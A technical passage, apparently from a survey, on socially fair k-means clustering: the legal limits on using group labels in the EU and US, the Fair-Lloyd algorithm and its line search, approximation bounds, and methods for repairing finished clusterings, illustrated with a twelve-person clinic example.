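The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these regulations, also removed disparate impact (discrimination through a rule's results) from Regulation B in 2026. The CFPB now maintains that the Act provides no liability for disparate impact, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and community development association sued in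 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Theirs is the second suit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Lenders can still measure gaps, but the change gives them less reason to.

| Rule | Effect on group labels | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Prohibits processing ethnicity, religion, health and similar data, with exceptions | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
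| AI Act, Article 10(5) | Allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data against bias | Deleted on 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Allows providers and deployers of AI systems to do so, under strict conditions | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties, including bias checks | Oblige providers to examine their data for bias | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
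| Digital Omnibus amending the GDPR | Would add an exception for sensitive data in AI development | Proposal; Council position agreed in October 2026 |
| Regulation B, limits on asking | Prohibits most questions about race, religion and sex | In force |
| Regulation B and Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, duty to collect | Require mortgage lenders to ask | In force |
| Regulation B, 2026 amendment | Removes disparate impact | Published 22 April 2026, effective 21 July 2026, under challenge in court |

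### Is it unequal treatment to correct a gap by group?

Suppose two towns have twelve homes in exactly the same places. In the first town, the labels match the twelve-person example, so the socially fair clinics are at about 1.5 and 23.9. In the second, two of the six people at 0 belong to B, and the two people at 4 belong to A. Clinics at 1 and 23 then give both groups an average cost of 5, and the socially fair method leaves them there. The six people at 0 travel about 1.5 kilometres in the first town and 1 kilometre in the second, only because the group labels differ.

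An opponent of using labels would call this discrimination, because the people at 0 did nothing to cause the gap, yet they travel farther because of who else belongs to their group. The correction is also imprecise, because it helps people according to where they live, whatever their group. Anyone from A who moved to kilometre 4 would gain as much as the members of B who live there.

A defender of using the labels can reply that plain k-means isn't neutral either. It puts the clinic beside the people at 0 because there are more of them, even if they live together because of a history of segregation. Ignoring the labels leaves the resulting disadvantage in place and hides it. Also, two people at the same spot always go to the same clinic, whatever their labels. The labels affect the choice of a rule that then applies to everyone alike.

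This reply works for socially fair centres but not for proportional mixing, which may send two people with identical features to different clusters because their labels differ. The objection is therefore stronger against mixing, especially if one cluster gets cheaper loans than another. It is weaker when a city is choosing between clinic sites and nobody has a prior claim to the nearest one.

US law tends to support the objection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded firefighters' promotion exam results because too few black candidates had qualified. The city would have needed strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. That was an employment case, but a lender who corrects clusters by race could face a similar argument, and the CFPB's change would make the disparate-impact defence harder to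 use. The same CFPB rule also prohibits or restricts targeting special credit programmes by race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. The EU has gone the other way on data protection. Article 4a explicitly covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, but it does not exempt the correction from anti-discrimination law.

### An auditor who returns only group averages

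One compromise is to give the labels to a separate auditor. The builders of the clustering send the auditor each person's coded identity and squared distance to the nearest centre. The auditor matches these to the labels and returns only the average for each group. In the twelve-person example, the builders would learn that A's average cost is 3 and B's is 9, without learning who belongs to B.

Outside auditors have used a version of this to examine online advertising. The platform knows who saw each advertisement but reports only totals, so the auditors choose an audience whose race or sex they know from public voter lists. As Imana and colleagues explain, they show this audience two advertisements at the same time and compare who receives each, which rules out other causes such as differences in who is online. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues used this design to show that the delivery of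 job and housing advertisements was skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser targeted all groups equally. Their work helped prompt a US government lawsuit against Meta. Meta settled in 2022 and agreed to deploy a system to reduce the skew. Only a few states record race in their voter lists, so auditors elsewhere have to infer it.

An auditor who reports each group's average cost can show whether a gap exists, how large it is and which of several candidate clusterings has the smallest one. The averages don't show whether group B's cost of 9 comes from distant centres or scattered members, or whether the gap differs between clusters. To answer these questions, the auditor would have to give the builders each group's head count, mean and scatter in every cluster. But the builders could then calculate every group's cost for any position of the centres, as long as people stayed in the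 same clusters, and place fair centres almost as if they held the labels.

Repeated answers have a similar effect, because the builders can keep moving the centres and asking again until the gap closes. This is a slower version of level (a). A report that calls a method attribute-blind should therefore state how many answers the builders received before they fixed the centres.

Group averages can also reveal which group a person belongs to. Since the overall average in the example is 5, the builders can deduce that B makes up (5 − 3)/(9 − 3), or a third, of the population. A dishonest builder could learn far more by sending invented costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 2,048 for the twelfth person. Every set of people then has a different total, so multiplying B's average by four, its number of members, shows who they are. The auditor can prevent this by calculating the distances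 from the features and centres, but must then hold the features too. Limiting the number of questions, refusing to report on small groups and adding random noise to the answers all reduce the remaining risk, but they make the audit less precise.

In the EU, Article 4a bars an organisation that holds ethnicity data for bias correction from passing them to other parties, so it can't simply give its labels to an outside auditor. It is safer for the auditor to obtain the labels independently, for example with people's explicit consent, and for the builders to send only coded distances. The article doesn't define "other parties", and it is unclear whether the term includes a contractor working under the organisation's instructions.

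## Moving the centres when group labels can be used in training

Builders who may use the group labels can place socially fair centres directly, instead of trying different positions and asking an auditor about each one. The usual method is Fair-Lloyd, which is Lloyd's algorithm with a different rule for moving the centres. Ghadiri and colleagues published it together with their version of the worst-group objective.

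### The Fair-Lloyd algorithm

For two groups, A and B, the algorithm starts from k provisional centres and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each person to the nearest centre, whatever their group.
2. Keep those clusters fixed, and move all k centres to the positions that make the larger of the two group average costs as small as possible.

Step 1 assigns each point to its nearest centre, as in plain k-means. Step 2 then chooses the centres that minimise the larger of the two groups' average costs for those clusters, whereas plain k-means would move each centre to the mean of its cluster. Step 1 never increases a point's distance to its centre, so neither step can raise this cost. The algorithm stops when the clusters no longer change.

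Like Lloyd's algorithm, Fair-Lloyd can stop at a local optimum, so it also needs restarts. The analyst should keep the run with the lowest worst-group cost, which may not have the lowest total cost. If someone is equally far from two centres, either algorithm has to try both assignments before stopping, because one of them may allow a further improvement.

### Why a fair centre lies between the two group means

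In step 2, we can immediately rule out most positions for each centre, even though a centre has as many coordinates as there are features. In a cluster with members of both groups, the scatter of each group's members around their own mean is fixed, so moving the centre changes a group's cost only through the centre's distance to that group's mean.

If a centre lies off the line segment joining those two means, moving it to the nearest point on the segment brings it closer to both means, by Pythagoras' theorem. This lowers both groups' costs, and so the larger of the two, which means the best centre must lie on the segment. With 100 features, this reduces the choice for each centre from 100 numbers to one, the distance xᵢ between the centre of cluster i and A's mean in that cluster.

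The two group average costs are then

cost(A) = s_A + Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ²

cost(B) = s_B + Σᵢ βᵢ (Lᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here αᵢ is the fraction of A in cluster i, βᵢ is the same fraction for B, and Lᵢ is the distance between the two group means in cluster i. The constants s_A and s_B are the groups' average scatter, which doesn't depend on the centres.

### One weight for all the clusters

There are still k distances to choose, and a gain for B in one cluster can make up for a loss in another. But at the best positions, no small movement of the centres can lower both groups' costs at once, because the larger cost would then fall too. This means that some weighted average of the two costs must be level there, with a slope of zero in every xᵢ. Call the weight on A's cost γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, and give B's cost the weight 1 − γ. Setting the slope to zero gives

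γ αᵢ xᵢ = (1 − γ) βᵢ (Lᵢ − xᵢ),

and therefore

xᵢ = (1 − γ) βᵢ Lᵢ / (γ αᵢ + (1 − γ) βᵢ).

The same γ applies to every cluster, so one number determines all k centres.

The formula makes each centre a weighted mean of its members, in which each member of A has weight γ/n_A and each member of B has weight (1 − γ)/n_B. If γ equals A's share of the population, everyone has the same weight and the result is plain k-means. At γ = 1 every centre is at the mean of its members from A, and at γ = 0 it is at the mean of its members from B. If a cluster has members of only one group, its centre stays at their mean.

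### The line search

Raising γ moves every centre towards A's mean, so A's cost falls and B's rises. The two costs can therefore be equal at only one value of γ, and the algorithm can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It tries the middle of the range, then raises γ if A has the higher cost and lowers γ if B does. Ten trials locate γ to within a thousandth.

Sometimes one group has the higher cost for every γ. The search then runs to the end of the range and puts the centres at that group's means. This happens in the earlier example with a single centre, where A's cost is higher even when the centre is at A's mean.

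The search is fast because each trial uses only αᵢ, βᵢ, Lᵢ and the two constants, not the individual records. These quantities come from each group's size, mean and scatter in every cluster, which can be computed in one pass through the data. The search also works for equalising each group's excess over its own best cost, since subtracting a constant from a group's cost doesn't change its slope.

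### The twelve-person example

In the left-hand cluster, A has six of its eight members and B has two of its four, so α₁ = 0.75 and β₁ = 0.5. The group means are at 0 and 4, so L₁ = 4. In the right-hand cluster, α₂ = 0.25, β₂ = 0.5 and L₂ = 6. Neither group has any scatter, so s_A and s_B are zero.

| γ | Left centre | Right centre | Cost of A | Cost of B | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 24.00 | 5.92 | 4.88 | Raise γ |
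| 0.75 | 0.73 | 22.40 | 1.84 | 11.84 | Lower γ |
| 0.625 | 1.14 | 23.27 | 3.66 | 7.80 | Lower γ |
| 0.5625 | 1.37 | 23.65 | 4.73 | 6.23 | Lower γ |
| about 0.526 | 1.50 | 23.86 | 5.41 | 5.41 | Stop |

Plain k-means corresponds to γ = 2/3, A's share of the population. The formula then gives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so the centres are at 1 and 23, as before, and the costs are 3 and 9. At the fair solution, each member of B counts about 1.8 times as much as a member of A.

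After the update, everyone's nearest centre is the same as before, so the algorithm stops.

The search can also end with the groups' costs still unequal, as happens from a bad start. Suppose the provisional centres are at 0 and 4, so that the first cluster contains only the six people at 0. All four members of B are in the second cluster, and their mean is 15. Even with the second centre at 15, B's average cost is 121, far above A's, so the search moves γ towards 0 and leaves the centre at 15. The two people at 4 are now nearer to the first centre and switch to it. The next round produces the fair centres in the table.

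### Labels place the centres but do not assign people

Fair-Lloyd moves the boundary between the two clinics from kilometre 12 to about 12.7, but a newcomer still goes to the nearer clinic without giving a group label.

An organisation can limit who handles the labels by having one team run Fair-Lloyd and pass on only the coordinates of the centres. The software that assigns customers or patients then never receives a label. The team can also delete the labels after training, although it will need new ones if it recomputes the centres.

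### More than two groups

With three groups, each centre lies in the triangle formed by the three group means in its cluster. In general, with m groups, it is a weighted average of the group means:

cᵢ = Σ_g γ_g α_g,i μ_g,i / Σ_g γ_g α_g,i

Here μ_g,i is the mean of group g's members in cluster i, α_g,i is the fraction of group g in that cluster, and the weights γ_g add up to 1.

There is no longer a single number to adjust, but for fixed clusters we can still solve a convex programme to find the centres and the smallest θ such that no group's average cost exceeds θ. Standard software can do this because every local minimum is also a global one. Searching directly over the weights γ_g is less safe, because the worst-group cost is not always a convex function of them. Ghadiri and colleagues give an example of this with three groups and two clusters.

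They nevertheless search over the weights in their experiments, because it is quick. Their method, called multiplicative weights, gives every group the same weight at first and then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the centres from the current weights, and then each group's average cost.
2. In round t, reduce each group's weight by the fraction (F − f_g) / (D√(t + 1)), where f_g is the group's cost, F is the highest group cost and D is the largest difference between F and any group's cost.
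3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The worst-off group's weight is not reduced, and the best-off group's weight is reduced most. In the twelve-person example, A's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.77, 0.59, 0.42 and 0.57, moving above and below the right value of 0.526 in smaller and smaller steps. The line search is clearly better for two groups, but it has no direct equivalent for five.

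This method may stop before it reaches the best centres, so it needs a test of how close it has come. For any centres that the weighted formula produces, the best possible worst-group cost lies between the lowest and highest current group costs. At γ = 0.5 in the example, the group costs are 4.88 and 5.92, and the best possible worst-group cost is 5.41.

This always holds because the centres given by the formula minimise the weighted average of the group costs. Moving to any other centres therefore can't lower every group's cost. At least one group's cost stays the same or rises, so the worst-group cost at the new centres is at least as high as the lowest group cost at the original ones.

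The certificate is weak if one group is naturally much better off than the rest. In the single-centre example, the best costs are 100 for A and 36 for B, so the test gives a lower limit of only 36, although the optimum is 100. Applying the test to the worst-off groups alone fixes this. With A alone, the lower limit is 100, which proves that the centre is optimal. In the experiments by Ghadiri's team, the certificate showed that the results were within 0.01 of the optimum for the existing clusters. It does not show whether a different division of people would be better.

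*Socially Fair Center-based and Linear Subspace Clustering* describes a method that instead solves the convex programme directly in each round. The programme needs only each group's mean in each cluster, weighted by the number of group members there, so five groups and ten clusters require 50 points however many people are in the data. The paper compares this method with Fair-Lloyd from 50 starting positions. They performed about equally with two groups, but the direct method had a lower worst-group cost on census records with five racial groups and on bank records with three age groups. It ran for only 20 rounds, against 100 for Fair-Lloyd. The direct method therefore looks like the better choice for more than two groups.

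A third option is to add a penalty to the k-means objective. *UniFair* includes a version that minimises the overall average cost plus λ times the worst group's average cost. Each round moves the centres a small step, and the penalty pulls each centre towards the worst-off group's mean in its cluster. The pull is stronger in clusters with more of that group's members. The analyst must choose λ and the step size. In the twelve-person example, any λ above about 0.27 gives the same optimum as Fair-Lloyd, but on real data the analyst can't know the threshold in advance.

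### Weighting each group by the inverse of its size

An analyst can get part of the benefit with ordinary k-means software by weighting each person by one over the size of their group. This weighted k-means minimises the utilitarian objective, which is the sum of the groups' average costs.

Abbasi and colleagues prove that this can't go too far wrong. The argument has four steps:

1. Let Θ be the lowest possible worst-group cost. With the centres that achieve it, each of the m groups has an average cost of at most Θ, so the sum of the averages is at most mΘ.
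2. The lowest possible sum, over all choices of centres, is therefore also at most mΘ.
3. If the k-means algorithm returns a solution within a factor c of the lowest sum, its sum is at most cmΘ.
4. No single group's cost can exceed the sum, so the worst-group cost is at most cmΘ.

If the algorithm finds the exact optimum, then c = 1 and the loss is at most a factor equal to the number of groups. In the twelve-person example the loss is much smaller, with a worst-group cost of 5.92 instead of 5.41.

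The factor of two can nearly be reached, however. Suppose that A has one member at kilometre 0 and one at 10, B has one at 20.1 and one at 1,000, and there are three clinics. The groups are the same size, so weighting has no effect. The sum is lowest when A's two members share a clinic at kilometre 5, which gives A an average cost of 25 and B a cost of 0. If the people at 10 and 20.1 share a clinic at 15.05 instead, each group has an average cost of about 12.75.

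Ghadiri and colleagues prove the same bound and suggest starting Fair-Lloyd from the weighted solution. The guarantee still holds, because Fair-Lloyd never raises the worst-group cost. But starting there doesn't help in the example with three clinics. Once A's two members share a cluster, the search puts their clinic at 5, nobody is nearer to another clinic, and the algorithm stops with a worst-group cost of 25. The weighted solution should be one of many starting points.

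### How close an efficient algorithm can get to the best

The inverse-size bound weakens as groups are added, and combining sex, race and age can easily produce dozens of groups, so theorists have looked for algorithms with a better guarantee. The table gives the main results for squared distances, with m groups, n people and k clusters. The factor is the highest possible ratio of the algorithm's worst-group cost to the lowest achievable worst-group cost, and ε is any small positive number.

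| Approach | Factor | Centres | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-size weights | m times the factor of the k-means algorithm | k | Polynomial |
| Linear programme with distance limits | A constant times log m / log log m | k | Polynomial |
| Repeated rounding | About 98 | k + m | Polynomial |
| Repeated rounding, then trying subsets | About 882 | k | Grows like kᵐ |
| Repeated rounding on simplified data | About 98 | k | Polynomial for fixed m, with an exponent that grows like m² |
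| Search among extra centres | 9 + ε | k | Exponential in k |
| General scheme, centres anywhere in space | 1 + ε | k | Exponential in k |

The standard method for such problems is to solve a linear programme that allows "fractional" centres, such as half a clinic in each of two places, and then round them to whole ones. Abbasi and colleagues showed why the simplest version can't guarantee a cost below m times the best possible. In their example, m people each form their own group, all live at the same distance from one another, and share m − 1 clinics. The linear programme can place a fraction 1 − 1/m of a clinic at every home, so that each person travels only 1/m of the distance on average. With whole clinics, somebody has to travel the full distance, which is m times as far. They avoided the problem by allowing more centres. For example, with up to 2k centres, their method guarantees a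 cost of at most four times the best for k centres.

Makarychev and Vakilian, in *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering*, kept to k centres and limited how far away a person's centre may be. For a large enough radius, one group's cost would exceed the whole budget if everyone within that radius of a person were further than that radius from every centre. The best solution must therefore have a centre fairly close to that person, so the programme can exclude more distant centres for them. This lowers the factor from m to a constant times log m / log log m.

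No polynomial-time algorithm can improve on that result by more than a constant factor unless every problem in NP has a much faster algorithm than anyone expects. Bhattacharya and colleagues proved this, and their proof holds even when all the data points lie on a line. But the proof concerns large numbers of groups, and with two or five groups the constant matters more than the logarithms.

To do better, an algorithm must use more centres or more time. Ghadiri, Singh and Vempala (2022), in *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering*, obtained a factor that does not grow with the number of groups, m, by opening at most one extra centre per group. They also reached exactly k centres by trying all subsets, or by first simplifying the data, but the running time then grows quickly with m. A guarantee of at most 98 times the best cost has no practical value on its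 own, but on three benchmark data sets their algorithms did better than earlier ones with guarantees. They left open whether a constant factor is possible with k centres in time that is polynomial in n and k but may depend on m in any way.

When there are few clusters, a running time exponential in k can be practical. In *Tight FPT Approximation for Socially Fair Clustering*, Goyal and Jaiswal (2021) first open many more than k centres, with a total cost close to the best possible with k, and then test every set of k among them. At least one of these sets always has a cost within a factor of about 9 of the best possible. They also prove that no algorithm with this kind of running time can do better for general distances, assuming the gap exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

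Their limit applies when the centres have to come from a fixed list, such as a set of available buildings. In k-means a centre can be anywhere, and Abbasi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Approximation Schemes for Clustering with General Norm Objectives*, give a method for this case that can come as close to the optimum as the analyst likes. (The first author is Fateme Abbasi, not Mohsen Abbasi, who was first author of the paper that proposed the worst-group objective.) Restricting the centres to a list makes the problem harder even with straight-line distances. Abbasi, Banerjee and Byrka (2023), in *Parameterized Approximation for Robust Clustering in Discrete Geometric Spaces*, improved the factor of 9 only very slightly in that setting, and proved that no method with the same kind of running time can get arbitrarily close to the optimum there.

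No one appears to have improved these bounds since. Vakilian's survey, which covers work up to 2025, still lists the log m / log log m result as the best known in polynomial time. *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (Cheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses proportional mixing. It lowers the approximation factor from about 5 to about 3 when the number of features is fixed, and proves that 3 is the limit for polynomial-time algorithms, even when the data points lie on a line.

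An analyst cannot use this theory to determine how far a particular Fair-Lloyd result is from the best possible one. The practical check is still to run the algorithm from many starts and compare the results.

### What Fair-Lloyd achieved on real data

Ghadiri and colleagues compared Fair-Lloyd with Lloyd's algorithm on three data sets: US census records, photographs of celebrities' faces, and records of credit card customers. They rescaled the features to have the same mean and variance, and ran both algorithms from the same 200 random starting positions, for 200 rounds each.

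| | Census records | Face images | Credit customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 48,842 | 13,232 | 30,000 |
| Features | 103 | 1,764 | 21 |
| Worse-served group | Women | Women | People with less education |
| Extra cost of that group, Lloyd's algorithm | Up to 15% | Up to 11% | Up to 12% |
| Difference between groups, Fair-Lloyd | None | 0.4% to 1% | None |
| Rise in total cost | At most 2.2% | At most 4.1% | At most 0.3% |
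| Rise in running time, on average | 4% | 8% | 4% |

Before clustering data with many features, analysts often use principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the features with a few combinations of them. PCA can describe one group less accurately than another. The team therefore ran the comparison on the original features, on features compressed with PCA, and on features compressed with a version of PCA designed to treat the groups equally. Fair-Lloyd closed the gap in all three cases.

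They also tested Fair-Lloyd on the five racial groups in the census records, where Lloyd's algorithm had given one group an average cost up to four times that of another. Fair-Lloyd brought the five costs together as the number of clusters grew. With more than two groups, the fairest centres may not give every group the same cost, so some difference can remain when there are few clusters.

The total cost rises only slightly because plain k-means centres are at a minimum of it, where a small move barely changes the total but can change each group's cost much more. In the left-hand cluster of the twelve-person example, moving the centre from 1 to 1.5 raises the total cost from 24 to 26 but lowers the cost of each member of B from 9 to 6.25. Moving it twice as far would raise the total by four times as much. Closing a moderate gap therefore adds little to the total cost, but closing a very large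 one may add much more. The twelve-person example had a much larger gap than any of the three in the table, and its total cost also rose more, by 8%, from 60 to about 65.

The team measured the costs on the same records it used to place the centres. Equal costs on those records don't guarantee equal costs for next year's customers, especially for a small group, whose few members may not be typical. Placing the centres with one part of the records and measuring the cost gap between groups on the other would test this.

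The comparison also omits the simplest competitor, weighted k-means with inverse-size weights. That method might have closed much of the gap on these data, and an analyst would want to know how much Fair-Lloyd improves on it. Two of the data sets are also only loosely related to a decision about people. A large squared distance between two photographs doesn't obviously harm anyone, and the census and credit distances depend on how the team rescaled the features.

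In the experiments, the team also had complete labels, took them as correct, and considered sex and race separately. Average costs can be equal for men and women, and across racial groups, but still be high for Black women, for example. Fair-Lloyd can treat each combination of sex and race as a group, but these groups have fewer members, so their average costs are less reliable.

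## Repairing a finished clustering

Fair-Lloyd uses the group labels in every round of training. If analysts are not allowed to see the labels, they can run plain k-means on the other features and give the clustering to a colleague who holds the labels and can repair it. This repair works with any clustering software. Davidson and Ravi (2020), in *Making Existing Clusterings Fairer*, defined the task as changing a given clustering as little as possible to make it fairer while keeping its quality good.

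### Moving people one or two at a time

Simoes and colleagues applied Rawls's difference principle to this task. They describe each clustering by the average utilities of the better-off and worse-off groups. Each clustering can then be plotted as a point with these two numbers as coordinates, and a repair is a path from the k-means point towards points where the worse-off group has a higher utility.

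Each step on the path moves people between clusters. An R1 step moves one person and an R2 step moves two. In every round, the algorithm calculates both utilities for each candidate move and then applies three rules:

1. If some moves raise both groups' utilities, make the one that gives the highest average utility over the whole population.
2. Otherwise, consider the moves that raise the worse-off group's utility and lower the other group's. Discard any move if another is better for both groups, and make the remaining move with the highest overall average.
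3. If no move raises the worse-off group's utility, stop.

Discarding moves in rule 2 makes no difference, because a move that is worse for both groups also has a lower overall average. Rule 2 therefore picks the helpful move that harms the population least, even if it helps very little.

With 1,000 people and five clusters, there are 4,000 possible single moves but nearly 8 million pairs. In a sample of these pairs, about 62% lowered the worse-off group's utility. Simoes and colleagues therefore evaluate the single moves first and keep those that help the worse-off group. They rank these moves by that group's utility and, separately, by overall utility, then build pairs only from the top 1% to 5% of each ranking. This leaves at most about 80,000 pairs. The shortcut relies on an assumption they don't prove, that a move which doesn't help on its own can't help as part of a pair.

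### How moving one person helps others

Abbasi and colleagues point out that moving people between clusters can't help anybody if the centres stay fixed, since each person's nearest centre is already the best one for them. Moving people can help because the centres are means, which shift when someone joins or leaves a cluster.

In the twelve-person example, the only single move that helps group B is to reassign one of the two members of A at kilometre 20 to the left-hand cluster. The left-hand clinic then moves from kilometre 1 to 3.1 and the right-hand one from 23 to 24, so B's average distance falls from 3 kilometres to 1.4. But A's average distance rises from 1.5 kilometres to 4.9, and the reassigned person must travel 16.9 kilometres, although the other clinic is 4 kilometres away.

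The three rules would choose this move because no other move helps B. Group A would then be worse off than B was at the start. One person has less effect on the mean in a larger population, so a single step is unlikely to overshoot this badly.

### A repair that an ordinary restart outperformed

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 people from US census records, 267 women and 733 men, with 500 from each of two income classes. The features included age, education, occupation and working hours, but not sex. They ran k-means with five clusters from 5,000 random starts and considered the results in which women were the worse-off group. The repair started from the result with the highest overall utility, and the benchmark was the result with the highest utility for women.

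The repair took 261 steps with R1 and 152 with R2. Each R2 step moves two people, so R2 made 304 reassignments, more than R1. The two paths were almost identical, and both ended with equal utility for women and men.

Neither path reached the women's utility in the best restart of plain k-means. Men were better off than women in that restart, while the two groups were equal at the end of both paths. The repair therefore closed the gap but left both groups worse off than in the restart. This result comes from one sample with one number of clusters, and Simoes and colleagues conclude that the method needs better moves.

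### Choosing among restarts

The experiment suggests a much cheaper first repair:

1. The analysts run k-means from many starts without the labels and keep every result, not only the one with the lowest total cost.
2. Someone with the labels calculates the group average costs for each result.
3. The organisation uses the result with the lowest worst-group cost, perhaps considering only those whose total cost is close to the minimum.

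An outside auditor can do the second step and return only averages. Everyone still goes to the nearest centre, so nobody needs an explanation of their assignment and newcomers are easy to assign.

Returns diminish quickly with more runs. Cordeiro de Amorim proved that the r-th run has at most a 1/r chance of beating all earlier ones, since each of r independent runs is equally likely to be the best. The proof concerns total cost, but the same argument applies to worst-group cost. The hundredth run therefore has at most a 1% chance of being an improvement, and 5,000 runs yield at most about nine improvements on average. The bound does not cover the size of the improvements.

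Choosing among restarts can't move a centre towards the smaller group in a cluster, because every k-means run ends with each centre at the mean of its members. In the twelve-person example, every start gives the same clustering. Restarts may also differ little on real data. Kim and colleagues ran k-means++ from five starts, and the standard deviation of the total cost was about 1% of the average on two sets of census records and 8% to 9% on bank records. Runs with similar total costs can still treat the groups differently, but small variation in total cost often means the clusters are nearly the same.

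*Fair Clustering with Minimum Representation Constraints* (2024) measures fairness by the number of clusters in which each group has a majority, not by distance. Choosing the fairest of 100 runs brought "only marginal improvement". In records of credit card customers, the number of clusters with a majority of men and the number with a majority of women differed by up to 11.

If the best restart still has a large gap, the person with the labels can keep that restart's clusters and run Fair-Lloyd's line search once. The search moves the centres without moving people between clusters, and in the twelve-person example it is enough to reach the socially fair centres.

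### Helping the worst-off group in each cluster

*Towards Fairer Centroids in k-means Clustering* (Simoes, Deepak P and MacCarthaigh, 2024) argues for fairness inside each cluster. If group B's members are scattered in one town, the socially fair method may compensate by moving the clinic in a distant second town towards the B members there, even if group A is already worse served in that town.

Their method, Fair-Centroid, instead minimises

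(1 − λ) × (average cost over all people) + λ × (average, over the k clusters, of the highest group average cost in each cluster).

The analyst chooses λ between 0 and 1. In the second part, a small cluster counts as much as a large one. The algorithm starts with provisional centres and clusters, and alternates two steps:

1. Go through all the people once, trying each person in every other cluster with the centres fixed. Make a move immediately if it lowers the objective.
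2. Keep the clusters fixed and shift the centres in small steps that lower the objective. This pulls each centre towards the mean of the worst-off group in its cluster.

With λ = 1/2 in the twelve-person example, the centres are at 2 and 23. Within each cluster, the two groups now have equal average costs, 4 on the left and 9 on the right. Their overall average costs still differ, because three quarters of A but only half of B are in the lower-cost cluster.

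| Repair | Centres | Average cost of A | Average cost of B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or choosing among restarts | 1 and 23 | 3 | 9 | 60 |
| One line search | 1.5 and 23.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 65 |
| Fair-Centroid, λ = 1/2 | 2 and 23 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 68 |
| One R1 move | 3.1 and 24 | 44.9 | 2.4 | 369 |

The reassignment step can lower the objective by making a badly served person worse off, because moving them out of a cluster lowers their group's average there. Suppose the two members of B in one cluster have squared distances of 1 and 9, averaging 5, while A's members average 1. In a second cluster, A is the worst-off group, with an average of 12. Moving the member at 9 to the second cluster, where their squared distance is 10, lowers the highest group average in the first cluster from 5 to 1. The highest average in the second cluster stays at 12 as long as B's average there is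 below that. If the population is large, the objective falls even though one person is further from a centre and nobody is closer.

Simoes and colleagues compared Fair-Centroid with Lloyd's algorithm and Fair-Lloyd on 46,033 census records, grouped by sex and then by race, and on 30,000 credit card customers, grouped by sex. They used 3 to 12 clusters with λ = 1/2 and averaged the results over 100 runs. To measure unfairness, they rescaled the distances in each cluster to the same mean and variance, computed the variance of the group averages within each cluster, and averaged these variances over the clusters.

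Fair-Centroid had the lowest unfairness on this measure throughout, while Fair-Lloyd was sometimes worse than plain k-means. The total cost rose comparatively little. But the group that was worst off overall had a higher average cost under Fair-Centroid than under plain k-means. Simoes and colleagues defend this by noting that helping that group further could harm another group that is the worst off in some cluster, which matters if both have been historically disadvantaged. This defence is convincing if each cluster is a separate service, but weak if the aim is to narrow the overall gap between women and men.

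Fair-Centroid is also slow. With five clusters, it took about 80 minutes on the census records, because both steps proceed by small improvements.

### Switching a few people near the boundary

The repairs so far concern distance. In *A Computational Approach to Improving Fairness in K-means Clustering* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the aim is proportional mixing. The method runs k-means, finds the two clusters whose group ratios are furthest apart, and switches people between them until both are within about 5% to 10% of the population's ratio. To limit the rise in total cost, it chooses people near the boundary, using one of two rules:

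- **Nearest outsiders.** Sort the people in the two clusters by their distance to the *other* cluster's centre, and start with the closest.
- **Mixed neighbourhoods.** Look at each person's 5 to 15 nearest neighbours and calculate the Gini index, Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of neighbours in cluster j. The index is 0 if they all belong to one cluster and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two. Start with the highest values.

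Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on seven small data sets of 145 to 1,473 records each. They measured unfairness by how far the group shares in each cluster differ from those in the population, weighted by cluster size. The two rules reduced unfairness equally on each data set. It fell from 0.09 to 0.01 on student performance records, but only from 0.32 to 0.27 on a second set of student records.

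They report that clustering quality hardly changed, but a large increase in cost can appear as a small drop in their measure of quality. That measure is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters, and the k-means cost is the rest. On the hepatitis C records, the first rule lowered quality from 85.0% to 79.9%, so the cost rose from 15.0% to 20.1% of the total variation. The price of fairness was about 1.33, and unfairness fell from 0.03 to 0.02. The cost rose by less than 5% on most of the other data sets. It fell on the student performance records, so the original k-means run was not optimal, and more restarts might have improved it.

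Zhou and colleagues did not report group average costs, so their results don't show whether either group ended up further from its centres.

Repairs that keep the k-means centres and change only the assignments can also give poor clusterings, because those centres may be badly placed for the fairness rule. *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* (2021) calls this reassignment the fair assignment problem. In an example adapted from *Fair Clustering with Minimum Representation Constraints*, two people from different groups live at kilometre 0, and two members of a third group live at 100 and 101. There are three clinics, and each group must be the majority at one of them. K-means puts the clinics at 0, 100 and 101. To satisfy the rule with those clinics, one person has to travel 100 kilometres and another 1, for a total cost, in squared distance, of 10,001. Two clinics at 0 and one at 100.5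 would satisfy the rule at a total cost of 0.5.

### Assigning someone to a centre that is not the nearest

Chierichetti and colleagues noticed that under proportional mixing the best clustering may assign someone to a centre other than the nearest one, which leaves that person with a longer journey or a less accurate profile.

Someone assigned in this way could appeal to standards of individual fairness. *A New Notion of Individually Fair Clustering* (2021) describes two from earlier work: similar people should be in the same cluster, and each person should be closer on average to the members of their own cluster than to those of any other. The person at kilometre 20 whom the R1 move sends to the left-hand clinic could complain on both grounds. Another person from the same group at the same spot still goes to the clinic 4 kilometres away. The moved person is also, on average, 19 kilometres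 from the others in the left-hand cluster, compared with 4 kilometres from those in the right-hand cluster.

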